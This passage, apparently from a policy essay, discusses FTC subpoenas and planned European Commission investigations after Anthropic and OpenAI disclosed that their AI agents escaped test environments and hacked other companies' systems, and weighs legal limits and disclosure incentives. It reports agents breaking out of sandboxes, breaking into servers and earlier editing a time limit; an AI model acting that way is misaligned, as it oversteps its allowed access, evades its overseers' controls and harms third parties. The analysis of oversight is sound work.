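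The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, had begun an inquiry over the summer. CBS News reported in mid-October that the FTC had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

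These actions show that officials were still responding. *The Lemoine Effect* gave reason to expect little reaction, since AI systems had been evading restrictions in tests for years. Its claim that the world "has done nothing in response" to such signs is now out of date. The essay does say that a much more blatant sign might get a reaction, and breaking into another company's servers is more blatant than editing a time limit.

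It is less clear that the earlier minor incidents contributed to this response. Officials may have responded to July's break-ins because of everything that came before, or because these were worse. Major AI companies were themselves calling for slower development, and an American election was approaching. Separating these influences would require comparing how officials treated two similar incidents, one early and one late, but AI has changed too quickly for such a pair to exist.

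Subpoenas and formal investigations are a substantial response to break-ins that did little reported harm, but a slow one if Amodei's forecast is right. The earliest date in his range is mid-March 2027, so an investigation that opened in December would have about three months to reach a result. Most Americans say they want the development of more capable agents to slow, but neither inquiry would slow it by itself.

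Some of the shortfall comes from the law. The FTC is relying on its power over unfair and deceptive business practices, which fits a misleading safety claim better than an agent that escapes from a test. In Europe, some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts the companies' testing outside the AI Act. If they are right, officials could not use the Act to respond to a warning from those tests, however alert they were. The exemption would work like a suppression rule, agreed for good reasons before anyone knew that an agent could get from a test into someone else's servers.

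The inquiries could also lead to fewer warnings. Anthropic and OpenAI came under scrutiny for incidents they had disclosed themselves, and a competitor may conclude that it is safer to disclose less. Aviation avoids this problem by sending voluntary reports to an agency that doesn't regulate airlines. AI companies have no such arrangement with the FTC or the Commission.
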